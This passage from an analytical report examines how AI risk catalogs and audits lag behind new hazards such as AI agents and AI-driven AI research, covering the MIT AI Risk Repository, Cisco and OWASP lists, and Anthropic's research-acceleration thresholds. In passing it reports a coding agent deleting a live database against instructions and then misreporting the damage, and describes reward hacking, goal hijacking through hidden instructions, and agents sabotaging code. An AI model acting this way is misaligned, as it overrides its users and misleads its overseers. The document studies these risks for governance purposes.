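Franklin argues that the governance documents do not yet recognize these two subjects as distinct risks, and that the table shows this lag. The first claim may be right, but the scores can't establish it. The table has no row for agents, so Franklin had no scores for how the 21 documents treat them and had to know about agents from elsewhere to notice the omission. Testing the claim would require two new rows and 42 more scores. Even if all 42 were zero, the headline average would fall only from 0.64 to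 0.60.

### A list taken from the policies it compares

The MIT and CSET mapping could find that no federal document mentions AI welfare because its list came from a separate body of work. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) built its list from the policies it compared, which were eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read these documents line by line, without using language models, and recorded the risks that each one explicitly named. They grouped the resulting 314 risks into 45 broader categories, then 16, then 4.

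Each of the 314 risks comes from at least one of the 24 documents, so each has a breadth across those documents of at least 1/24, or about 4 percent. A risk that all 24 documents omitted could not appear on the list.

The method worked well for finding differences between policies. The researchers sorted the company documents into 13 sets. More than ten referred to attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, but only six explicitly discussed the unsafe autonomous operation of systems. Google's policy for its Gemma models was the only one to mention unlicensed practice in accounting and government services. This is more useful than a list compiled from academic papers for a company that wants to know what its competitors prohibit.

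The researchers left out companies' frameworks for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, because they wanted to compare legal prohibitions on how people use AI. A danger that companies discussed only in those frameworks would have been missing from the list. The researchers also left out policies from Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba that they considered too general to add new categories.

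High coverage of such a list isn't always desirable. DeepSeek's policies covered the most categories, and the researchers note that it was the only company in the study serving the European Union, the United States and China. Some of the categories came from Chinese rules against content that harms "state interests" or "national unity", and the paper says enforcing these amounts to censorship. A company that left out such a rule would appear to have a gap in its coverage.

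### Agents in the Eticas comparison

A more recent audit had a category for agents from the start. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) present the catalog used by Eticas, an AI auditing company. They developed it while assessing more than fifty systems, and it groups 70 detailed risks under ten broad categories. They compared the eight public categories, including "Agentic AI", with 18 laws, standards and other catalogs.

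The comparison found close matches for bias and fairness, privacy, and security in at least ten of the 18. It found close matches for agents in only five, three of which are frameworks with controls specifically for agents: AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile, and a list of the top ten security risks for agents from OWASP, a software security organization. The EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have only weak matches for agents. The other eleven have none, including ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization.

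The remaining two close matches are IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that only the three specialized frameworks and IBM's atlas cover agents directly, and that all four date from 2025 or later. But their table also lists AIR 2024, which is older, as a close match, probably because it has a category for the unsafe autonomous operation of systems. If so, some company policies were already addressing part of the problem in 2024 under a different name.

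The table may also overstate coverage. Each entry records the best match for any risk in a category, and "Agentic AI" combines seven risks, so the five close matches are an upper limit on how many of the 18 cover the subject fully.

The table seems too strict in at least one place. It shows no match of any kind between the Eticas category "Agentic AI" and the MIT AI Risk Repository. But one of the two groups in that category covers conflicting objectives and cascading failures among agents, which is very close to the Repository's definition of multi-agent risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match the frameworks by hand and describe the results as tentative. A reader who relied on this table would wrongly conclude that the Repository ignores multi-agent risks, which are one of its 24 categories.

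Galdon Clavell and colleagues recognize that a comparison organized by their own categories can't reveal a missing category, which "simply never appears as a row". To look for omissions, they reversed the comparison and checked their catalog against the twelve risk areas in NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI. Their catalog covered seven directly and four partially but lacked intellectual property. They acknowledged this gap, explaining that a system audit cannot measure questions of copyright and patents.

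This check improves on comparing documents with a single list, and it takes little work. But it can find a missing risk only if the second list includes it. The NIST profile is one of the eleven frameworks with no match for agents, so if Eticas had left agents out of its catalog, the check would still have found seven areas covered, four partly covered, and intellectual property as the only gap.

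## How long AI agents took to enter the catalogs

Eticas has a category for AI agents, while the MIT AI Risk Repository has one only for agents that interact. This difference is partly due to timing, because catalog makers can list a risk only after somebody has described it and they have found the description. The dates on the catalogs' pages show roughly how long that took for agents.

### The stages of entry lag

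Five things usually happen before an audit can report a gap for a new risk. People start using an AI capability, and a researcher describes a hazard that comes with it. Someone then includes the hazard in a framework that covers many risks. The editors of a catalog find that framework and give the hazard a category. Finally, an auditor uses the revised catalog. Writing *t* for the date of each event,

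entry lag = *t*(catalog) − *t*(paper) = [*t*(framework) − *t*(paper)] + [*t*(catalog) − *t*(framework)].

The first bracket depends on the people who write broad frameworks, and the second on the catalog's editors. The audit adds a delay of *t*(audit) − *t*(catalog).

Multi-agent risks went from framework to audit in eight months. Lewis Hammond and co-authors published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025. The Repository included it in April, in an edition that already had the multi-agent category, according to the version of Slattery and colleagues' paper that describes that edition. In October, MIT FutureTech's *MIT AI Risk Repository Releases Impactful Findings* (2025) announced the first mapping of AI governance documents against the Repository.

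The stages can also happen in a different order. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which introduced the work by Hammond and co-authors, noted that most of the dynamics they describe had not yet emerged. These dynamics include feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another, and goals or abilities that arise only in a group of agents. The Repository therefore had a category for interacting agents before most of these problems had appeared in practice.

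The date of the first paper is harder to establish. Economists were writing about collusion between pricing algorithms in the 2010s, more than five years before the catalogs had a category for it. The delay was probably much shorter for cascading failures among agents built on language models, because such agents are newer. The multi-agent category includes both hazards, so a single figure for how long it took to enter the catalogs would mean little.

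Risks from an agent acting alone have a different history. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025, but researchers had described some of the hazards before then. Slattery and colleagues name two frameworks in the Repository that explore agents: a 2023 review of the risks of artificial general intelligence, led by Scott McLean, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which Iason Gabriel and co-authors published in April 2024. Both were in the Repository's first edition in August 2024.

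The hazards of single agents entered the Repository's database within four months of Gabriel's report, but they still have no category of their own. Audits score only the categories, so for auditing purposes these hazards have yet to enter the catalog.

This may be because most failures of a single agent fit an existing category, so the team had no need to add one. For example, an agent that games the measure of its own success can go under "AI pursuing its own goals", because that category's definition mentions reward hacking. Multi-agent risks were also concentrated in a few frameworks. In the April 2025 edition, they made up about 3 percent of all entries, although only 5 percent of the frameworks mentioned them. Material on single agents was more scattered. Among the frameworks that specified a type of AI, eleven were about language models and nine about generative AI, but only one about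 AI assistants.

### The Repository's releases and update plan

The release history of the MIT AI Risk Repository lists four editions:

| Release | Frameworks added | Entries added (approximate) | Months since the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 4 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 4 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 8 |

The MIT AI Risk Repository team planned quarterly updates for 2025 but published only two that year. In the 2026 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues describe "biannual" reviews instead.

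There is no sign of a further release in 2026. In August, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of its own pages still listed the December 2025 update as the latest. In November, the initiative's *About Us* page listed more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks, which matches the April 2025 edition. The index is the better evidence, because an introductory page can easily fall behind the database it describes.

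The dates of the releases also make the contents look more recent than they are. The team has searched the literature systematically only once, on April 4, 2024, four months before the first edition. The only terms for danger in that search were "risk", "harm" and "hazard", but security researchers often write about threats, attacks and vulnerabilities. The search would have missed a paper called "A taxonomy of threats to language-model agents" unless its abstract or keywords mentioned AI and included "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

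Since that search, new frameworks have entered the Repository only when somebody recommended them. The team asks experts, including those who wrote existing frameworks, for suggestions, and anyone can submit a document through a public form. Between May 2024 and March 2025, Slattery and colleagues received 44 recommendations and accepted 22. Between March and December 2025, they received 78 and accepted 9, so the acceptance rate fell from 50 to 12 percent.

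This drop is harmless if most of the rejected documents repeated older classifications, but serious if most of them each covered a single new hazard in depth, because the inclusion rules would then be keeping out a growing share of new research. The team publishes a record of every inclusion and exclusion, so an auditor could read the 91 rejected recommendations and look for hazards that the list lacks.

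### How long the documents added in December 2025 had waited

Four of the nine documents in the December 2025 release show the range of delays. The UK government wrote the discussion paper *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* for its AI safety summit in November 2023. *Risks of AI Scientists*, by Tang and co-authors, covers agents that can run experiments and make discoveries on their own, and sorts the dangers by the user's intent, the scientific field and the effect on the outside world. Anwar and co-authors set out 18 challenges in making language models safe, some of which concern agents. Perlo and co-authors cover embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

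The release notes give only a year of publication for the last three, so their delays are ranges.

| Document | First published | Delay until December 4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* | For the November 2023 summit | About 25 months |
| Tang and co-authors, *Risks of AI Scientists* | 2024 | 11 to 23 months |
| Anwar and co-authors, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* | 2024 | 11 to 23 months |
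| Perlo and co-authors, *Embodied AI* | 2025 | At most 11 months |

The UK paper already existed when the team ran its search in April 2024, but the search covered an academic database and preprint servers, where government papers rarely appear. The paper was then left out of three releases. One of its annexes, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* by the UK's Government Office for Science, entered the catalog in December 2024, a year before the main paper. A risk that appears in both documents therefore took about 14 months to enter, rather than 25.

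A document's delay can be longer or shorter than a risk's entry lag. It is longer if the risk entered the catalog earlier through another source, as in the UK case, and shorter if somebody described the risk years before the document did. The work by Anwar and co-authors, which includes safety failures among multiple agents, entered eight months after the Repository had a category for them, so its long wait did not delay that category.

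The Repository still had 24 categories after the December 2025 release. The nine documents added about 200 entries to the database, but no rows to audits that use the list of categories.

Delays vary widely even within one release. Six of the nine frameworks added in April 2025 first appeared as preprints with a known month, and their delays were 1, 2, 6, 9, 10 and 18 months. The same team applied the same rules to all six, so much of the variation probably comes from when somebody recommended each one. The shortest delays show that the editors can work quickly once they know about a framework.

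### Why a paper on a single hazard has to wait

Slattery and colleagues include documents whose main purpose is to propose a structured classification of AI risks that apply across locations and industries. They exclude book chapters, theses, commentaries, and documents not in English. They also exclude work limited to one country, one sector, or one very specific tool, such as the image generator DALL-E, and work that only cites existing classifications.

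The exclusion that matters most for new hazards removes documents about a single category of risk. The team added it after registering the study's protocol, to keep only the most relevant documents, and gives the example of a paper solely about different types of unfair decision-making. The exclusion is sensible, because research on bias alone could overwhelm a small team and there is little point in counting how many of the 24 categories a paper covers when it is about only one.

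But new hazards often appear first in specialized work. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) classify 37 risks connected with the accounts, keys and access tokens that AI agents and other software use. One concern is that a series of authorized steps can have a combined effect that nobody approved. For example, if a company lets an agent read its customer database, create files and email suppliers, the agent has the permissions it needs to send the customer list to a supplier, even though nobody decided to allow that.

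The Repository's rule would probably exclude this paper, because all 37 risks concern identity and access. The hazard would then enter the Repository only after the author of a broader framework read about it and included it, and somebody recommended that framework to the team. This could happen quickly if the subject became fashionable, but could otherwise be delayed indefinitely.

The team has sometimes been more flexible than the rule suggests. The framework by Hammond and co-authors is entirely about multi-agent risks, and the one by Coghlan and Parker is entirely about harm to animals. Both could count as broad because each describes many different harms, but by that standard a classification with 37 entries could count as broad too. At least one reviewer screens each submission, and a different reviewer might well decide a borderline case differently. The multi-agent category may exist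 because the team read the rule generously.

The Repository also accepts only documents that classify risks. If a company reported that its new agent deleted files during a test, or a user documented an agent that spent money without permission, neither report would qualify. Someone else would first have to make such cases part of a framework.

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that frameworks for agents start to go out of date before practitioners adopt them, because the technology now changes within months. This is a general observation, which they do not measure. They propose six broad domains that should stay the same while the specific risks within them change. This would reduce the need for revisions, but an auditor who scored only the six domains would have the usual problem with merged categories.

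### Agents in other catalogs

NIST's generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, dates from July 2024. It has no risk area for agents, partly because it covers systems that generate content. NIST's cybersecurity center later started a project on agent identity and authorization, which Kurtz and Krawiecka date to 2026.

OWASP listed a risk from agents almost a year before the NIST profile. Its first top ten for applications built on language models, from August 2023, included "excessive agency". This means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so it can do damage when something goes wrong. The entry applies whether an attacker tricked the model or the model made a mistake. OWASP published a separate top ten for agents in December 2025.

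The nonprofit research organization MITRE maintains MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of techniques attackers use against AI systems. In October 2025 the catalog gained 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacks on agents, such as planting false information in an agent's memory. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects reports of individual flaws. Its maintainers rebuilt it in 2026 to include agents and multi-agent systems, and added 277 reports in the same release.

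Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains how the network equipment and security company revised its catalog. The first version marked which threats applied to agents, and the second adds a three-part group called "agentic autonomy failures". "Excessive agency" means an agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval. "Goal drift" means it changes its task without being told to. "Reward hacking" means it pursues the appearance of success, perhaps by interfering with the check on its work.

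Cisco distinguishes goal drift from "goal hijacking" by where the agent's new direction came from. An agent that starts deleting files because a web page contained hidden instructions has been hijacked, while one that starts deleting them because it decided the project needed tidying has drifted. The two problems need different defences, since filtering hidden instructions would stop only the first agent.

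Casper and Mindermann's report grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and the organizers published it in July with a companion report on agents. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks, including least privilege, interruptibility and the stability of groups of agents. An auditor could turn most of these protections into risk categories. "Least privilege", for instance, implies the risk that an agent has more access than its task requires. The report acknowledges that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than some of the others.

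The table puts these catalogs in order of date, with the Repository's multi-agent category for comparison.

| Catalog | Date | Content on agents |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP top ten for language-model applications | August 2023 | One risk, "excessive agency" |
| NIST generative AI profile | July 2024 | No risk area for agents |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | April 2025 | A category for interacting agents |
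| MITRE ATLAS | October 2025 | 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking agents |
| OWASP top ten for agents | December 2025 | The whole list |
| AVID | 2026 | Reports of flaws in agents and multi-agent systems |
| Singapore companion report | July 2026 | Ten principles for managing agents |
| Cisco, second version | July 2026 or later | A group for failures that need no attacker |

### Whether security lists move faster

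OWASP's security list included the risk of a single agent exceeding its authority in August 2023, a year before the Repository existed, and the Repository still has no category for it. OWASP had no clear lead on risks from interacting agents. The Repository had a category for these by April 2025, eight months before OWASP's top ten for agents, but an OWASP guide from February 2025 already covered attacks on communication between agents.

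Cisco's catalog suggests that security lists can also be slow to add new risks. In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco now classifies the incident as excessive agency. The second version of its catalog mentions events from July 2026 and dates the first version to nine months before the second, so the first appeared in October 2025 at the earliest. The deletion was public by then, and OWASP had listed excessive agency for two years, but Cisco's first version had no group for such failures.

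The likely reason is that security catalogs start from what an attacker wants to do. Nobody attacked the company whose database disappeared, so the incident did not fit. Security lists may add new attacks on agents quickly but take longer to add failures that agents cause without being attacked. OWASP avoided this problem by defining its entry by the agent's excessive permissions, whatever the cause of the damage.

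Still, there are good reasons to expect security lists to add new risks faster on average. AVID can add a flaw as soon as somebody reports it, without waiting for anyone to write a framework, which removes the first bracket from the formula for entry lag. Companies also use these lists in their own products. Cisco has written detailed rules for its categories, which a language model uses to classify an agent's behavior as, say, reward hacking. A failure with no category would go unlabeled in that system, so the people who run it have a practical reason to notice the omission, whereas a coverage audit doesn't alert the Repository's editors to missing categories.

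Security lists are this fast partly because they cover less. AVID's new reports include a flaw that let people reach files outside the intended folder and another that let them bypass an authorization check. These are familiar software problems in new products, and recording them takes less judgment than deciding whether agents are eroding people's skills. An auditor who replaced the Repository with a security list would gain several categories for agents but lose those for inequality, power centralization and the devaluation of human effort.

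Frequent revision also makes catalogs harder to compare over time. Cisco's second version merged jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) into goal hijacking because researchers often disagreed about which of the two an attack belonged to. It then reassigned the old jailbreak code, OB-002, to the new group for agent failures. An auditor who tracked coverage of OB-002 across the two versions would be comparing rules about jailbreaks with rules about agents that exceed their authority.

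## AI-driven AI research, a risk held inside a broader category

AI-driven AI research means using AI systems for the research and engineering that produce better ones. AI agents now do much of the work of building new AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists this risk only as one item within a broad category, so audits that use its 24 categories cannot show how many laws address it.

### How the risk arises

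AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyze results, and the better models that result then do more of this work. The main worry is that models will improve too fast for safety testing, security work and government oversight to keep up, and that a company may start using its next model before anyone understands the last. Outsiders may not notice, because companies do much of this work internally with models they have not yet released. An AI system could also make mistakes in code that few people read, or deliberately sabotage it.

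The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders estimate its Claude models write more than 90 percent of the company's code, counting scripts and experiments. Its developers produced on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents existed, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 survey, 130 employees gave a median estimate that the company's Mythos Preview model had raised their output fourfold, which Anthropic considers slightly too high.

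Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explains how the two are related. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so if efficiency grows at rate *s* and compute at rate *c*, capability grows at *s* + *c*. Suppose AI doubles this total while compute grows as before. The new growth rate of efficiency, *s*′, must then satisfy

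*s*′ + *c* = 2(*s* + *c*), so *s*′/*s* = 2 + *c*/*s*.

If compute had been growing half as fast as efficiency, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. If both had been growing at the same rate, the factor would be 3. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter about equally, which makes the rate of algorithmic progress proportional to √(labor × compute). With the same compute, doubling that rate takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she estimates the current gain in labor at perhaps tenfold, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

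The estimate depends heavily on the square root. If labor mattered twice as much as compute, its exponent would be ⅔ instead of ½, and tripling the rate would take only about five times the labor. But under either assumption, researchers have to become much faster before overall progress doubles.

Lawmaking has no comparable speed-up. Hung and colleagues found that some enacted federal provisions on AI took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. If AI progress doubles in speed, as much of it will happen in 664 days as previously happened in 1,328 days, which is more than three and a half years.

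### One of eight dangerous capabilities

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's taxonomy includes AI-driven AI research in the category "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which it defines with eight examples: deception, weapons development, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, cyber-offense, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it, and self-proliferation is its ability to spread copies of itself.

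The definition suits some forms of the risk better than others. It attributes mass harm to malicious people, AI systems with the wrong goals, or failures in the AI system. An agent that secretly weakened its successor's safety training would fit. The definition fits less well if a company's research moves faster than anyone can check, but its models work as intended and nobody is malicious. A coder might reasonably file that case under "governance failure", which includes oversight that fails to keep pace with AI development, or under "competitive dynamics", which is about developers racing one another.

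Hung and colleagues found that 123 of their 684 federal documents mention dangerous capabilities and 40 cover them well. That gives the category a breadth of 18 percent and a depth of 32.5 percent. It ranks ninth of the 24 categories on both measures, so someone looking for neglected risks would have little reason to examine it.

These counts do not show how many documents address AI-driven research, because the category combines eight capabilities. A bill on models that help people make nerve agents and a bill on models that design other models each count as one mention. Anywhere from 0 to 123 documents could therefore address AI research, and anywhere from 0 to 40 could cover it well.

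Weapons and cyberattacks seem the most likely subjects. They have their own category, which 112 documents mention, but the published counts do not show how many documents fall in both categories.

Slattery and colleagues also sorted the Repository's risks by cause. Only 13 percent of the risks they sorted concern the time before deployment, while 62 percent concern the time after it, which is another hint that research inside companies receives little attention.

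However, the 13 percent is a poor measure of attention to AI-driven research. It includes different problems, such as biased training data. It may also exclude some relevant cases, because the scheme defines "post-deployment" as after a model has been trained and deployed, without specifying whether a company's internal use counts. A coder could classify an unreleased model that already runs experiments in its developer's laboratory as either pre-deployment or post-deployment.

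### Recoding the federal documents

An auditor could find the missing number by scoring the documents again with a separate row for AI-driven research. The row would need a careful definition, because "AI research and development" in a federal bill usually means people doing research on AI. A keyword search for the phrase would return unrelated bills, such as one that funds university laboratories. A workable definition might be "harm that arises because AI systems do a substantial part of the work of developing AI".

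Two people could then read the 123 documents independently and score each from 1 to 3 on this definition. The nerve-agent bill would drop to a 1. A bill that mentioned in one sentence that AI might accelerate its own development would score a 2. A bill that required companies to measure the acceleration, report it and add safeguards when it reached a stated level would score a 3. Each reader would make 123 judgments, compared with 984 for scoring all eight capabilities separately.

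The other 561 documents also need checking, since the language model may have filed the risk under governance failure or competitive dynamics, or missed it. If an auditor read a random 100 of them and found none that addressed AI-driven research, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 17 of the 561 (3 percent) do. An exact count would require reading them all.

### How company policies define the risk

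AI companies have named this risk in their safety policies since 2024. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and has repeatedly changed how it defines the risk. The table shows how the threshold has changed, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a history of the later versions. "Effective scaling" means the combined growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

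| Effective date | Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 2.1 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| February 24, 2026 | 3.0 | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| April 2, 2026 | 3.1 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it refers to AI capabilities overall and not to researchers' productivity |
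| July 8, 2026 | 3.4 | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that Anthropic observes or expects |

The April clarification made a large difference. On Cotra's figures, researchers might have to work about ten times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast, so a threshold of doubled productivity would be much easier to reach than one of doubled progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still current in early December.

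The 2025 thresholds led Anthropic to ask what a particular model could do. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company wanted.

A company can name AI-driven research in its policy and still assess the risk poorly. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR considered the employee survey too small and its questions too coarse. It also objected that the overall argument missed the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. An audit with a row for AI research would probably still have given the report a high score, because the report devotes a whole section to the subject.

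The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a broader category for model autonomy. Since April 2025, the framework has had a separate category for AI self-improvement. AI can reach the highest level in that category by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included thresholds for machine learning research since its first version in May 2024. An auditor could record that all three companies cover the risk, but a threefold acceleration would exceed Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's.

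Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk analysis, from February 2026, also has separate assessments for cyber offense, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. All five would fit in the MIT taxonomy's single category of dangerous capabilities. But the assessment of AI research concentrates on agents that expand their own memory and tools, which is only a small part of what companies mean by AI research.

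Public rules are less explicit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists the ability to automate AI research among the model capabilities that developers should consider when they identify risks, but it is not one of the four risks they must assess in every case. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but it does not name AI-driven research.

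### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the pace of research inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

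METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic's models would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI assistance.

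The doubling is a central estimate. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's confidence interval as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Many of the tasks have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

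The public has much better evidence that progress sped up than that AI caused the speedup. METR published its estimate from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI.

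Anyone can test the models that companies release, but these tests cannot show what a company is doing with its unreleased ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold

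In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the factor-of-two threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

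Three versions of a securities filing, which Zinner compares, show how Anthropic's position changed over two weeks in late October and early November:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past.
- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

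On November 9, the day before the last of these, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the November 10 statement, which concerns the direction of the company's research as a whole rather than a single model.

Cotra had argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the line. She relied on METR's estimate of what had happened so far, while Anthropic relied on a forecast. The company has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

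It is reasonable to allow a threshold based on expectations, because benchmarks can show faster progress only after a company has done the research and trained the models. If Anthropic had to wait for several months of results before acting, its safeguards would come after the acceleration they were meant to manage. This is another form of entry lag, but the category already exists and the delay is in the measurement.

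GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that when the threshold is met, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap. These include keeping records of critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone. It may still choose to pause development.

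### Whether AI-driven research needs its own category

One objection to a separate category is that existing duties may already apply. Hung and colleagues point out that because AI is a general-purpose technology, existing safety standards may already govern specific uses, so lawmakers do not have to start from scratch each time. Under SB 53, for example, a developer whose research agent could contribute to a catastrophe as the law defines it must manage that risk, whether the agent designs models or does accounting. Rules on cybersecurity and incident reporting can likewise apply to AI systems that do research, even if those systems are not mentioned in the rules.

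A separate row could even make audits more misleading. SB 53 would probably score a 1 on it because the law doesn't mention the risk, so readers would see a gap where a relevant duty already exists. Splitting every broad category this way would also make the lists grow quickly. Separating the eight dangerous capabilities alone would raise the Repository's total from 24 categories to 31.

The objection is persuasive for harms that a particular system causes, such as an agent that sabotages an experiment or leaks a model. It is much weaker for the pace of AI research, because a company's research as a whole produces the acceleration. If a law had required Anthropic to test each new model against its AI research threshold, Mythos 5.2 would have passed on November 9, a day before the company announced that it had met the threshold.

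Anthropic now treats the two questions separately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, according to the company's October roadmap, policies to stop the release of dangerous models may also need to address the pace of AI development. Hung and colleagues also warn that a vague mention of a risk in a document may leave nobody accountable for it if no other framework applies.

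Adding AI-driven research to a catalog would not commit anyone to a new law. An auditor could avoid the false gap by recording two kinds of coverage for the new entry, one for documents that name the risk and one for documents that cover part of it through a general duty. Anthropic's policy would be the first kind and SB 53 the second. The nerve-agent bill would be neither, although it currently counts toward coverage of the broader category that contains AI research.

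## What incident records reveal that catalogs left out

An incident can enter a database even if nobody foresaw the risk behind it. Incident records could therefore reveal risk categories missing from a catalog, which a coverage audit cannot do. How well this works depends on which incidents people report and how the databases sort them.

### How incident databases collect reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports, mostly news stories, from members of the public and experts. Its editors review the reports and group those about the same event. People also select the cases in the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news stories automatically.

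The databases define an incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIID accepts an alleged "near harm", while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose and a nurse notices in time. AIID could list this as an incident, but under the OECD's definition it would only be a hazard.

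Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the three databases, merged duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, about two thirds of them from the OECD monitor. The total is imprecise because the monitor sometimes records a broad news story as well as the separate events in it. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so many harms go unreported that even an inflated count is probably a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

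### Sorting incidents into the Repository's categories

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has classified 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A language model summarizes the reports on each incident and assigns the incident to one of the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories. Mylius, who built the tracker, also has the model give a reason for each choice and assess whether the reports contain enough information.

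The model has to choose a category even when none fits, because the Repository's list of risk categories has no "other" option, though its scheme for causes does. An incident that belongs to a missing category therefore goes into whichever existing one seems closest, and the totals don't distinguish it from incidents that fit well. The initiative doesn't report how many incidents fit badly.

Some unlisted risks may be recorded under "lack of capability or robustness", which covers almost any unreliable performance. In AIID's summary of 988 classified incidents, 253 are in this category, more than in any other. They make up nearly all of the 261 incidents in the domain of AI system safety. The category is also the largest in *RiskNet* (2026), with about 20 percent of a set of incidents taken from the news. Many of these are surely ordinary errors that fit the definition. Still, an editor looking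 for missing categories could start by rereading them, because a driverless car that misjudges a distance and an agent that deletes a database against instructions could both be classified there.

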